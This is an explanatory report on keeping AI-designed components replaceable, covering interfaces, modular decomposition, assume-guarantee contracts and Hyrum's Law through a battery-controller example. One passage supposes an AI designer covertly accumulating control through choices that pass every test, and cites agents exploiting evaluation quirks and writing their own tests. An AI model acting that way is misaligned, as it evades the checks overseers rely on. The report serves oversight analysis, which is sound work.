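# Keeping AI-designed components replaceable: interface standards, interchangeability requirements and the influence of a dominant designer

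## Components, interfaces and the influence of one AI designer

Replaceability is the ability to take a component out of a system and install one from another designer, at an acceptable cost and delay, without redesigning the rest. Engineers and buyers have long wanted it because it makes repairs easier, lowers prices and gives some protection when a supplier fails. It may also serve as a check on AI. An AI designer is an AI system that produces designs (code, circuits, mechanical parts, molecules) which people or other systems then approve and build. A dominant designer is an AI designer responsible for a large share of the components in a system or an industry, so many small decisions that no approver looked at come from the same source. The argument for replaceability as a check is that a dominant designer has limited influence over a system if people can replace any of its parts with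 someone else's. However, a replacement has to fit the old part's interface, which the dominant designer may also have designed.

### Components, interfaces and modules

A component is a part of a system that people can specify, build and replace as a unit, such as a light bulb. Its interface is everything through which it and its surroundings affect each other. For a bulb, this includes the screw thread, the mains voltage, the heat that the lamp has to shed and the space under the shade. A module is a component whose internal parts depend heavily on one another and only slightly on anything outside, so its maker can redesign the inside without changing the interface. When bulb makers replaced the filament with light-emitting diodes, they changed almost everything inside the bulb, but the new bulbs still fit people's old lamps.

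The new bulbs flickered or hummed on many older dimmer switches. These dimmers work by cutting out part of each cycle of the mains current, and their makers had assumed the steady electrical load of a filament. The new bulbs had the right thread and voltage, but the dimmers depended on behaviour that no socket standard specified. Such behaviour is an implicit interface, and it is a common reason why a part that meets the written standard fails once installed.

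### Gauges and tolerances

An eighteenth-century gunsmith filed each piece of a musket's lock until it fitted its neighbours, so a piece from one musket would usually not fit another. French artillery officers under Jean-Baptiste de Gribeauval had begun to standardise cannon and shells, and the gunsmith Honoré Blanc applied the idea to muskets and showed officials that he could assemble locks from parts picked at random. The United States armories at Springfield and Harpers Ferry pursued the same aim in the nineteenth century. John H. Hall achieved interchangeable parts at Harpers Ferry in the 1820s, for a breech-loading rifle of his own design. By the mid-1830s, Simeon North's factory in Connecticut was making Hall rifles whose parts could be swapped with those from Harpers Ferry, so interchangeability no longer depended on a single workshop.

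Besides better machine tools, tolerances and gauges made this possible. A tolerance is the amount by which a part may miss its stated size. If a pin should measure 10 millimetres with a tolerance of 0.05 either way, it can measure anything from 9.95 to 10.05, and the hole must accept the largest pin allowed. A gauge is a hard metal pattern that turns a tolerance into a yes-or-no test, in which one end must slide into the hole and the other must not. Gauges wear, so an armory also kept a master set to check the working ones against.

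A part could pass every gauge in the armory and still be too soft to last, because the gauges measured only what their makers had thought to measure.

### How free choices add up

Any set of acceptance tests leaves some properties of a design open. Each of these properties is a free choice, which the designer makes.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gives an unusually clear view of the choices an AI makes when its instructions leave them open. Krishna and colleagues gave an AI agent a 219-word requirements document for a small processor, and in 12 hours it produced a complete layout in several variants. The document specified the instruction set and a five-stage pipeline, in which the processor works on several instructions at once, each at a different step. It also set the timing at the edge of the component, with incoming signals settling 70% of the way into each clock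 cycle and outgoing signals 20%. The agent had to match a reference simulator and score as high as it could on a standard speed test, but the other decisions were left to it. It chose a particular type of fast multiplier and ways of passing results early between stages, and Krishna and colleagues note that its instructions mentioned none of these.

The agent's design proposal also starts the processor at memory address 0x2000, a number that does not appear in the printed requirements. Another designer could replace the multiplier, which is internal to the component, without changing any program's results. The start address, however, is part of the interface, because software has to be stored where the processor begins executing. A replacement that started at a different address would fail until someone moved the software.

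Most free choices are harmless, and letting the designer make them is much of the reason for having one. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, a joint view from chip specialists at Meta, New York University and Stanford, point out that if people reward an agent only for correct function and for power, performance and area, nothing keeps it to conventional methods or patterns that humans can interpret. They see this as partly a gain, since the agent may find circuits that no engineer would have conceived. But it also makes designs harder to review, because an experienced engineer checks a colleague's design by tracing the reasoning and comparing it with known designs, and that stops working when the design follows no pattern the engineer recognises.

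All of this concerns one design at a time. Cumulative influence is the combined effect of one designer's free choices across many designs, each approved separately. An invented example, used throughout, shows how it can arise.

Suppose a grid operator runs 400 large batteries, each able to deliver or absorb 5 megawatts. Each has a controller that decides when the battery charges and when it feeds power back. One AI designed 320 of the controllers, and several other designers designed the remaining 80. When demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency drops, a controller must stop charging its battery and start feeding power back within one second. The acceptance test checks this response, but not how long the controller waits to resume charging after the frequency recovers. The AI chooses 60 seconds, a sensible round number, for every controller it designs.

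Each controller passes, and on its own adds only 5 megawatts of demand when it resumes charging, which has little effect on a large grid. But after a grid-wide disturbance, 320 batteries start charging in the same second and add 1,600 megawatts, roughly the output of one of the largest nuclear reactors, to a system that has only just steadied. Nobody approved that 1,600-megawatt step, and it does not appear in any of the designs. If 400 separate designers had chosen delays spread evenly between 30 and 90 seconds, all 2,000 megawatts would have returned at about 33 megawatts per second.

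Suppose that each free choice nudges some outcome one unit up or down. If 320 designers each make one choice independently and at random, most of the nudges cancel and the typical total is about 18 units (the square root of 320), compared with 320 units if one designer makes all 320 choices the same way. Testing a single design cannot distinguish these cases, because the nudge is one unit in both.

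Human designers' choices are not independent either, because they learn from the same textbooks, copy each other's code and keep the factory settings. The figure for a human-designed grid would therefore fall somewhere between 18 and 320. A dominant AI designer moves it closer to 320, depending on how consistent its choices are (researchers have measured such preferences in AI coding systems). Consistency can also help. If the 60-second delay happened to be the best one, the grid would have it in all 320 places, and the operator's engineers would have one behaviour to learn instead of dozens.

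None of this requires bad intent, and the AI in the example is only following a habit. Intent would make things worse, because a designer that wanted control over the system could choose acceptable options that together gave it that control, and every unit would still pass. It could also limit its influence to properties that the tests don't measure. A milder version of this is already a practical problem. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents improving a processor will exploit quirks in the evaluation if the set-up lets them, and they ran their tests in an environment that the agents could not access or change. Lee and colleagues, however, report many cases in which AI generates both the design and its tests, against the long-standing practice of keeping the two apart.

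### What AI systems design in late 2026

AI design is much further along in software than in any other field. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, developers propose changes through pull requests, which others review before merging. AI agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026, or 110 million, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The measure counts first drafts, not lines of code, and GitHub treats it as a minimum because it misses any agent that GitHub cannot detect (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). All of these changes still go through ordinary review. They also give reviewers more to check, since about 87% of the agent-started requests touch several files, compared with 79% of the others.

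Individual companies report higher shares. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also reports that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

These figures combine all AI systems, but cumulative influence depends on the share of a single system. Anthropic's codebase is the closest thing to a public example of a dominant designer. As of May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third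 of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. But a reviewer that checks each change for defects is poorly suited to detecting a pattern across thousands of changes when no single change is defective, and a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may well treat that model's usual design choices as normal.

Chips come second, and AI chip design has advanced quickly in 2026. After the processor layout in March, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described an agent that took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models. The paper lists the need for very precise specifications among the first version's limits. As agents outgrow that need, customers can specify less, and the agent decides whatever they leave out. In August the company Architect Labs announced an accelerator for which two people wrote the specification and an AI system did the rest of the design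 and verification in under two weeks.

The most striking result is from November, when Cui and colleagues used AI agents to improve BOOM, an open processor core that research teams had developed for more than a decade. In less than a month, with no human in the loop, the agents made it 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs. In the later stage they worked to reduce time per instruction. The core's area grew by 33% in the process. The system chose at random between agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to get a wider range of ideas, so the improved core has no single AI designer.

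None of these is a chip in mass production. The first is a layout, Architect Labs runs its accelerator on reprogrammable hardware, and the final BOOM figures come from a hardware-accelerated simulation. An AI designer already dominates software design in some codebases, but this is still only a prospect for chips.

AI systems also design proteins, which laboratories then make and test. These designs involve free choices too, because many different sequences can bind the same target and a binding test does not determine which one is used.

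### Limit, move or enlarge

Replaceability could limit the AI designer's influence over the 320 controllers, because the operator can remove any part. Once engineers spot the 60-second pattern, they can replace 200 of the controllers with ones from designers who chose other delays. Only 120 batteries would then charge in step, reducing the jump from 1,600 megawatts to 600. The replacement would take money and a few months, but it wouldn't require rebuilding the grid.

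Replacing components may also move the designer's influence into the interface. A new controller has to exchange the same messages, in the same format and at the same intervals, as the ones around it, and the AI designer settled most of those details when it designed the first 320. They have become a de facto standard, which everyone follows because most existing components do, although no standards body or law adopted it. If the operator writes its official interface by describing what the installed controllers do, it may include the 60-second delay. Every replacement would then have to wait 60 seconds, and the operator could replace all 320 controllers without shrinking the jump at all. Similarly, the screw thread in most household lamps goes back to Thomas Edison's company in the 1880s and remained the standard after the company's own bulbs were replaced.

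At worst, replaceability could increase the dominant designer's influence. A standard interface that accepts other designers' parts also accepts the dominant designer's parts at sites it does not yet supply. Perhaps the AI designer never won the last 80 sites because their older equipment had awkward connections. If those connections were standardised, its controllers would fit there too, and on neighbouring grids that adopted the same standard. If they were also cheaper and arrived sooner, operators would buy them. The AI designer's share could then rise from 80% to nearly 100%, even though every unit was replaceable. Buyers would be free to switch but have no reason to, so this would not be lock-in, the state in which changing supplier costs so much that the buyer stays even when a better option exists.

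These outcomes can occur together. In a single grid, the recharging delay might disappear when the old controllers are replaced, while the message format stays for decades and the AI designer's share of new orders grows. Replacing a component removes the design choices inside it but not those in its interface, so how long a choice lasts depends largely on where someone draws the boundary between the two.

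## Where to divide a system into replaceable parts

Each way of splitting a system into parts leaves different design choices inside the parts. Engineers often choose the split with a design structure matrix, a square table showing which design decisions depend on which others. They list the decisions, mark the dependencies, and reorder the table until the marks form groups. Each group becomes a module, and any dependency that still crosses between groups becomes a fixed rule that every designer has to follow.

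### A matrix for the battery controller

Suppose that designing one of the grid operator's battery controllers involves eight decisions. Four concern the grid: how often the controller samples the frequency, how it smooths noisy readings, how low the frequency must fall to trigger a response, and how long the controller waits before recharging. Three concern the battery: how the controller estimates the remaining charge, how much charging current it allows, and when the cooling fans run. The eighth is the format of the charge report, an internal message that carries the battery's charge level to the grid side.

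| Decision | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Charge report | – | | | | | | | |
| B. Sampling interval | | – | x | | | | | |
| C. Smoothing | | x | – | x | | | | |
| D. Trigger frequency | x | x | x | – | | | | |
| E. Recharging delay | | | x | x | – | | | |
| F. Charge estimate | x | | | | | – | x | |
| G. Charging limit | | | | | | x | – | x |
| H. Fan schedule | | | | | x | | x | – |

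An x means that the decision in that row depends on the decision in that column. For example, the trigger frequency depends on the sampling and smoothing because a noisy reading could cause a false trigger. It also depends on the charge report because a nearly empty battery should wait for a deeper drop in frequency. The fan schedule depends on the recharging delay because this designer counted on the 60-second wait to let the cells cool and set the fans to start only when charging resumes.

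In a real project, people list decisions in whatever order they think of them, so the marks are scattered. Engineers then reorder the rows and columns together until the marks form blocks along the diagonal, as they already do here. Decisions B to E form a grid-response module with seven internal dependencies, and F to H form a battery-care module with four. The recharging delay could move to the battery-care module, but then two dependencies (on smoothing and on the trigger) would cross the boundary instead of one.

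Both modules depend on the charge report, so the operator requires the battery-care module to report the charge as a percentage once a second. The remaining link is between the fans and the recharging delay. If the operator fixes the delay at 60 seconds, every new grid-response module will have to keep it or risk overheating the cells. The operator could instead add a temperature sensor and run the fans whenever the cells are hot. That removes the x in column E, and the delay then matters only inside the grid-response module. Replacing modules can then shrink the 1,600-megawatt jump, for the price of one sensor per battery.

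A matrix only helps with dependencies that somebody knows about. Engineers usually find dependencies by interviewing the people who do the work, but those people may not realise what they rely on. In an interview with The Innovation Show, the management scholar Kim Clark gives the example of the Chevrolet Vega, a small car that shook itself apart on the test track. Its makers had decades of unwritten knowledge about fitting parts together in big cars, and much of it did not apply to a small one.

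*Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) describes similar trouble with Intel's Itanium processor. A team of up to 500 people split the chip into modules and worked on them separately. When they first combined the modules in 1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. A new manufacturing process solved that problem, but then speeding up the signals in one module upset the timing in others. A single change could mean rework for several hundred people. Every module used the chip's area and affected its timing, and the original division had not accounted for this.

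### Choosing what to hide

Counting marks treats every decision as equally important. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) suggests starting instead with the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and designing each module to hide one of them from the rest, an approach known as information hiding.

Parnas's example was a small program that takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically. Most programmers would have made each processing step (reading, rotating, sorting and printing) a module and added a master control module. Parnas compared this with a version in which one module stores the text and the others call it to get the characters they need, so only that module depends on how the text is stored in memory.

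Parnas then considered five likely changes. Changing the input format affected one module in either version. Changing how characters were packed into memory, or no longer holding all the text in memory at once, affected every module in the step-by-step version but only the storage module in Parnas's. Storing the rotations in full, instead of keeping an index to them, affected three modules in the step-by-step version and one in Parnas's. Sorting the lines only as needed was also difficult in the step-by-step version, because the printing module required a finished list.

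Parnas also found a mistake in the improved version. The rotation module's interface specified the order of the rotations, although the other modules did not need a particular order. This ruled out a module that produced the rotations in alphabetical order, which would have made a separate sorting step unnecessary. Parnas called this a design error. An operator makes the same error by writing a 60-second delay into a standard only because the installed controllers wait that long.

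Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark developed the idea in their book *Design Rules* (2000), which also uses the theory of financial options to value the ability to swap modules. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, an example drawn from the book, defines a hidden module as one whose internal decisions do not affect decisions in other modules. Visible modules contain the design rules that designers of hidden modules must follow for the modules to work together. Replacing a hidden module designed by an AI therefore removes the AI's decisions inside that module but leaves in place any design rules the AI set in visible modules.

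Parnas's criterion needs an addition if the aim is to limit cumulative influence. An engineer who never expects the recharging delay to change might see no reason to hide it, but the choice matters a great deal when one designer makes it the same way 320 times. The list of decisions to hide should therefore include those whose effects could add up across many installations, even if nobody expects to revise them.

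### What an integrated design can gain

Dividing a system into modules can slow it down. Parnas warned that the information-hiding version would run more slowly if every request to another module were a separate procedure call. He proposed a tool that merges the modules' code when it assembles the program. Programmers still work on separate modules, though the running program may no longer have clear boundaries between them.

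Physical products have no such remedy. In *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005) took apart a desk phone, a mobile phone, a desktop computer and a laptop, and recorded which components were connected. About 3% of the possible connections between components in different modules existed in the desktop, compared with 15% in the laptop. The figures were 13% for the desk phone and 25% for the mobile phone. These percentages depend on where the researchers drew the module boundaries, but a measure less sensitive to that choice also rated the portable products as less modular. Four products are a small sample, although the result fits what engineers would expect, because portable products have to save weight, space and power.

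Combining several functions in one part can bring large gains. Hölttä and colleagues also discuss Boeing's blended wing body, an aircraft whose single continuous shape provides lift, holds the passengers and helps to steer. In Boeing's comparison, its fuel burn per seat was 32% below that of a conventional airliner with about the same capacity and range. But redesigning the wing would also mean redesigning the cabin.

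*Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2005) argues that systems carrying more power are harder to divide into independent parts. A digital circuit treats anything between 0 and 0.5 volts as a zero, so a small disturbance from a neighbouring part has no effect. A jet engine's rotor has no such margin and will explode unless it is balanced to within about a hundredth of a percent. In such machines, side effects such as vibration and heat can be as powerful as the main function, and a part behaves differently once installed. Tight limits on weight, space or energy also force designers to give each part several jobs.

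This is fairly good news for replaceability, because AI designs far more software than machinery, and software modules exchange signals rather than power. It also suggests placing boundaries where only signals cross. The temperature sensor in the battery example creates such a boundary. The fans respond to its reading, so their designer no longer has to know how long the cells rest.

Automated optimisation can make the problem worse. A program that receives only a score for the whole system will use any interaction that raises the score, even one that crosses a boundary between parts. In 1996, for example, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps the best. The algorithm configured a 100-cell corner of a reprogrammable chip to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one.

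After several thousand generations the circuit did this reliably, with no clock and fewer than 40 working cells. Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They apparently influenced the other cells through some physical side effect on the chip. The circuit also became less accurate when Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip. Nobody could have written a specification for one part of this circuit and asked another designer to supply it.

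Thompson's circuit is an extreme case. Ordinary digital chip design avoids such interactions by building from a library of tested cells laid out on a grid. Whitney notes that until about 1980 designers could shape each device to fit the space available. They gave up some efficiency because shaping each device this way would have made complex chips too slow to design. People who want replaceable parts from an AI designer can make a similar trade by including the module boundaries in the requirements and accepting a design that scores somewhat lower.

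### How large a module should be

The battery matrix also shows what happens when modules are too large or too small. If the whole controller is one module, replacing it removes all eight choices, but the operator has to buy and test an entire controller to change any of them. With two modules and the temperature sensor, seven choices are hidden inside the modules and only the charge report is visible. With eight modules of one choice each, seven choices would have to become fixed rules, because every choice except the recharging delay has another that depends on it. Very small modules are easy to replace, but replacing them removes almost none of the designer's influence.

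Ethiraj and Levinthal used a simulation to study how module size affects performance. Their system has 30 yes-or-no decisions that fall naturally into five modules of six. Each decision has a score between 0 and 1 that depends on its own setting and those of the decisions linked to it. The system's performance is the average of these scores, so random settings score about 0.5. The simulated designers do not know the natural modules and divide the decisions into some number of equal groups. In each round, they consider flipping one decision in each group and do so if it raises that group's score, whatever the effect on the other groups.

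After 100 rounds, designers who happened to use the five natural modules averaged 0.680. Those who treated the system as a single module reached 0.663 and were still improving slowly. With 30 modules, performance fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 because improvements to one module kept making neighbouring modules worse. Using three or six modules instead of five made no significant difference, so designers do not need to find the exact boundaries.

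Dividing too finely did less harm than dividing too coarsely only when the simulated firms swapped modules with one another, keeping the better of each pair, and never improved them internally. When the firms also improved their modules internally, very small modules again performed badly. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure of a system's structure should favour larger modules.

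That advice probably holds for AI-designed systems, whose parts will keep changing between replacements. But the simulation measures only performance, not the price of a replacement. An operator who can only replace a whole controller may put it off for years, leaving the AI designer's choices in place. The best module for limiting the designer's influence is therefore large enough to hide most of its design choices from the rest of the system and small enough that the operator can afford to replace it.

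### Who draws the boundaries

Someone can be very good at designing parts without knowing how to divide a system into them. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, call these two kinds of expertise component knowledge and architectural knowledge. In a room fan, component knowledge is knowing how to build the motor or the blade, and architectural knowledge is knowing how the motor, blade and housing affect one another.

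Once an industry settles on an arrangement of parts, its engineers rarely reconsider it. Carmakers did not reconsider the petrol engine for every new model. A fan company sets up a motor group and a blade group, and what it knows about how they interact turns into habits, such as who meets whom and which information people can ignore. These habits save time while the arrangement stays the same.

Henderson and Clark studied how changes in arrangement affected the makers of aligners, machines that hold a patterned mask over a silicon wafer while light prints the pattern. In early aligners the mask touched the wafer. Later ones left a small gap to avoid damage, so the mechanism that set the gap became critical. Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half the market for the older type, treated the new one as a minor modification. When customers complained of inaccuracy, Kasper blamed the customers'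 processing errors. Its engineers examined Canon's machine and judged it a copy of their own, overlooking the redesigned gap mechanism because they did not consider it important. Kasper left the industry in 1981. It had other problems too, but in all four changes of arrangement that Henderson and Clark traced, the leading firm failed to make the transition.

An AI designer may not get stuck in the same way, since it has no departments or weekly meetings, but the people around it could. If a dominant AI designer sets all the boundaries between parts, the operator's engineers and rival designers will get plenty of practice with individual parts but very little with how they interact. A rival could design an excellent grid-response module with a 60-second delay and never learn that the delay was there only for the fans. The operator's engineers might also judge new designs by the categories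 they learned from the AI's design, much as Kasper's engineers judged Canon's machine by the standards of the older type.

The AI could also unintentionally draw boundaries that make it hard to replace. If it designs grid response and battery care together, it has little reason to separate them, and it may produce one module that only a designer skilled in both could replace. Or it may separate them and list the recharging delay as a fixed rule. The interface would then look clear and well documented, so an approver would have no obvious reason to object.

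The module boundaries a dominant designer chooses can let competitors in. In the 1960s IBM divided its System/360 computers into modules with standard connections, and other companies began selling equipment that plugged into them without IBM's permission. Baldwin and Clark report that more than 200 firms had entered the computer industry by 1980, and that 80% of them made modules, not whole systems. Companies making equipment for IBM's machines could compete on everything inside their own modules, but they had to use IBM's connection points.

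AI might also help people other than the dominant designer draw the boundaries. Companies have seldom mapped their systems fully, largely because interviewing everyone involved is expensive and disruptive. An AI system could draft much of a matrix from code and design documents. An operator could get separate drafts from AI systems made by two different developers, investigate any dependency that appears in only one draft, and have its own engineers choose the groups. For the battery controller, it would be enough for one of those engineers to ask why the fans depend on the recharging delay.

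## Writing an interface that a replacement can meet

Once the fans have their own temperature sensor, the charge report is the only link left between the controller's two modules. The operator has asked for this report as a percentage, sent once a second. A rival designer could follow that instruction exactly and still supply a battery-care module that doesn't work, because the instruction doesn't specify what the percentage measures or what the module should send when a sensor fails.

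### What the document has to state

A complete interface document covers syntax, meaning, timing, resource use, behaviour on failure and physical fit. If the battery-care module is a circuit board that slots into the controller's cabinet, the entries might look like this:

| What to state | Entry for the battery-care module | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The report is a whole number from 0 to 100 | A new module sends 0.85 and the grid side reads it as zero |
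| Meaning | 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest charge allowed in use | The grid side counts on energy that the battery cannot deliver |
| Timing | Reports come once a second, never more than 1.2 seconds apart | The grid side treats a slightly late report as a fault |
| Resource use | The module uses at most 2% of the shared data link | Its traffic delays the frequency readings |
| Behaviour on failure | The module sends 255 when it has no reliable estimate | It repeats the last good value for hours |
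| Physical fit | The board has a set size, connector and heat limit | It fits the slot but overheats the board next to it |

Some procurement laws now require the document to be machine-readable, which lets software check its syntax. Meaning is harder to check. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) gives the example of stacks and queues, two ways of storing items. Both can have commands for adding and removing an item, in identical formats. But a stack returns the newest item and a queue returns the oldest, so a program written for one is unlikely to work with the other.

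Specifications often leave out abnormal conditions. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) says that manufacturers and suppliers repeatedly have to redo work because a specification omitted failure modes, interference through shared resources or boundary conditions. These gaps tend to show up late, when engineers integrate the parts. In a 2008 industry survey reproduced in the paper, 63% of integration and testing tasks in the car industry ran late, compared with 30% of architecture and specification tasks. However, specification tasks caused delays almost as often as integration tasks did.

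### Contracts and the substitution rule

An interface contract states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it must then guarantee. Engineers call the formal version an assume-guarantee contract and write it as a pair (A, G). The component has to deliver G only while A holds, so the contract helps establish whose part is at fault when a system fails.

A replacement must accept every environment that the old contract accepted, and guarantee at least as much in each. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014), in *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*, define this substitution rule with sets: the new contract must allow at least the old environments, and only implementations that the old contract allowed. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives a version in logic. For an old contract (A₁, G₁) and a new contract (A₂, G₂), both of these must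 hold:

- A₁ ⇒ A₂. Wherever the old assumptions hold, the new ones hold too.
- (G₂ or not A₂) ⇒ (G₁ or not A₁). Any behaviour that the new contract permits was also permissible under the old one. The "not A" terms are there because a component owes nothing once its surroundings break the assumptions.

Suppose a part's contract specifies that commands arrive every 100 milliseconds and that the part replies to each one within 20 milliseconds. A replacement that replies in 15 milliseconds qualifies because it guarantees more than the contract requires, but one that takes 25 milliseconds is too slow. Another replies in 5 milliseconds but needs a command every 50 milliseconds, perhaps because it treats a longer silence as a broken connection and shuts down. It doesn't qualify, because it assumes more than the contract guarantees.

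The numbers in the contract determine how many designers can compete. If the operator's installed part replies in 15 milliseconds and the operator copies that figure into the contract, the contract excludes every part that takes 18, even if the system would work well with them. Guarantees should therefore be based on what the rest of the system needs, and measuring the installed part is a poor way to learn that.

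Liskov and Wing worked out a similar rule for software objects and also considered replacements with extra features. One of their examples is a set whose users can insert items but not delete them. A replacement that adds a delete command could perform every old operation correctly and still cause failures, since one program might delete an item that another expects to find. Liskov and Wing therefore require the replacement to preserve the old object's guarantees about how it changes over time, whichever commands people use. Their definition covers only promises that nothing bad will happen. It would cover a promise that a battery never charges beyond its limit, but not a promise that it eventually recharges.

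The substitution rule saves work when several designers supply each side. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger show that if two contracts are compatible, designers can replace the component on either side independently and the new pair will still satisfy the combined contract. With five suppliers of grid-response modules and five of battery-care modules, the operator needs to check ten modules against their contracts instead of testing all 25 pairings.

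The same mathematics offers a way to detect cumulative influence before anyone builds a controller. Benveniste and colleagues point out that separately developed parts will fit together if their combined contracts satisfy the contract for the whole system. Suppose the operator's system contract allows recharging to add no more than 50 megawatts of demand in any one second. The controller contract doesn't restrict when recharging starts, so all 400 batteries could start in the same second and add 2,000 megawatts, which would violate the system contract.

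To fix this, the operator could require every controller to accept a delay that the operator assigns, and spread the delays widely enough to stay under the 50-megawatt limit. The delay then becomes part of the interface as a setting the operator controls, rather than as the AI designer's habitual 60 seconds. But someone first has to think of writing that limit.

### Hyrum's Law

The part that replies in 15 milliseconds meets the contract's limit of 20 milliseconds but could still fail once installed. Perhaps the old part always took 18 milliseconds, and the designer of the receiving module saved power by switching on the receiver 16 milliseconds after each command. The new part's replies would then arrive while the receiver was off, because the designer had relied on a delay that the contract didn't guarantee.

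Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, including behaviours that aren't in the interface's contract. Google's book on software engineering compares this rule, known as Hyrum's Law, to entropy, because engineers can plan for it and reduce its effects but can't get rid of it.

With enough users, a behaviour that an interface doesn't promise is nearly certain to matter to someone, even if almost everyone ignores it. If each of *n* users independently relies on the behaviour with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a probability of 0.001, that chance is about 1% with ten users, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000.

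The standard example is the order of items in a hash table. A hash table stores each item at a position calculated from the item's contents, which makes items quick to find but leaves them in no useful order. Most programmers know they shouldn't rely on that order, but some do anyway, even when the documentation explicitly warns against it, as *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* notes. The dependency can also be indirect. One program may ignore the order but pass the items on in that order to another program, whose author comes to rely on it.

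Behaviour that people rely on sometimes becomes part of the official contract. In 2016, a new version of the programming language Python happened to keep dictionary entries in the order programs added them. Its developers called this an implementation detail and warned against depending on it. Two years later they made it part of the language, so any replacement for the standard version of Python must now reproduce it.

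### How often compatible updates break things

The best evidence on how well a written interface works comes from software libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. Most libraries number their releases by a convention called semantic versioning. A major release may break programs that use the library, a minor release adds features without breaking anything, and a patch release only fixes bugs. Many programs therefore install minor and patch releases automatically.

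Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023), in *I depended on you and you broke me*, tested how safe this is on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. They randomly sampled 384 of the roughly 410,000 packages that had tests and a public repository. For each release in which a library had changed, they recreated the library versions of the time and ran the package's own tests. Library changes had broken 11.7% of the packages and 13.9% of their releases. Minor and patch releases, which should have been safe, each caused about 44% of the breaks. Library maintainers who fixed the problem took a median of seven days, while packages that had to recover without such a fix took about 134 days.

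One of the breaks took almost three years to appear. In November 2015 a library used in testing began to return a different type of object from one of its functions. Nothing failed, because the code that received the object didn't check its type closely. In August 2018 the maintainers of another library fixed a bug by making that check stricter, and a package that depended on both libraries would no longer install. Neither change looked dangerous on its own, and tests run between the two changes would have passed, however many were run.

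Studies of other languages give very different figures, mainly because they count different things. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) examined 119,879 upgrades of Java libraries and found that 83.4% followed the versioning rules. About 20% of the non-major releases contained a breaking change, but only 7.9% of the 293,817 programs in the study used anything that had broken. The share of non-major releases with a breaking change fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. The study checked only whether already compiled programs could still connect to the library, so a function that kept its name but began to return wrong answers would have counted as compatible.

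Breaking changes appear to be a bigger problem in the programming language Go. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) found that programs used only 3.1% of the features that library changes had broken, yet the changes to those features affected a third of the programs. Breaking a few heavily used functions can therefore affect more programs than breaking thousands of rarely used ones.

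*CratesBump* (Hassnain, 2026) sampled 450 pairs of consecutive releases of libraries written in the programming language Rust and ran an automatic checker on the 305 it could handle. Hassnain then read the code behind every warning. At least 14.9% of the minor releases and 8.7% of the patch releases broke the library's public interface, and the true rates may be higher because the checker can't detect changes in behaviour. Most of the minor releases came from libraries that had not reached version 1.0, but Rust's package manager treats such updates as compatible too.

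Changes in behaviour are probably the larger part of the problem. Hassnain cites a Java study that found two to four times as many functions with changed behaviour as with changed formats. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat program for choosing coffee shops, which used a library called lodash to pick three random items from a list. After an upgrade, the same function returned one item regardless of the number requested. The program kept running, stored an empty list of coffee shops and failed six tests, and none of the error messages pointed to lodash. The upgrade was a major release, so the version number showed that something had changed, but not what.

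Documentation is an unreliable guide to such changes. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that library developers had documented only 27.7% of the incompatible behaviour changes. Venturini and colleagues found some record of 78.1% of the breaks they studied, but they also counted bug reports and proposed fixes, which people may have written only after something failed. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, found that the 43 detection methods were accurate for changes in format but covered changes in behaviour poorly.

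In all of these cases, the people who broke the interface were maintaining their own library, knew its code and had usually promised compatibility. Someone who writes a replacement from scratch knows less about the old component's quirks and has to reproduce all the behaviour that users rely on, whereas an update leaves most of it untouched. Replacements will therefore probably break interfaces at least as often as updates do.

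### When one AI designs both sides

An implicit interface is harder to notice when the same AI has designed the components on both sides. Suppose each battery holds 10 megawatt-hours, and the controller keeps the charge between 10% and 90% of that to protect the cells. The AI that designed both modules treats these limits as 0 and 100 in the charge report. The interface document's only definition of the reported value is "percentage of charge".

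A rival's battery-care module reports the percentage of total capacity instead, which is a reasonable reading. When the battery reaches its lower limit, the new module reports 10. The grid-response module interprets this as a tenth of the usable energy, enough for almost ten minutes at full power. It commits that energy to the grid, but the battery delivers none of it.

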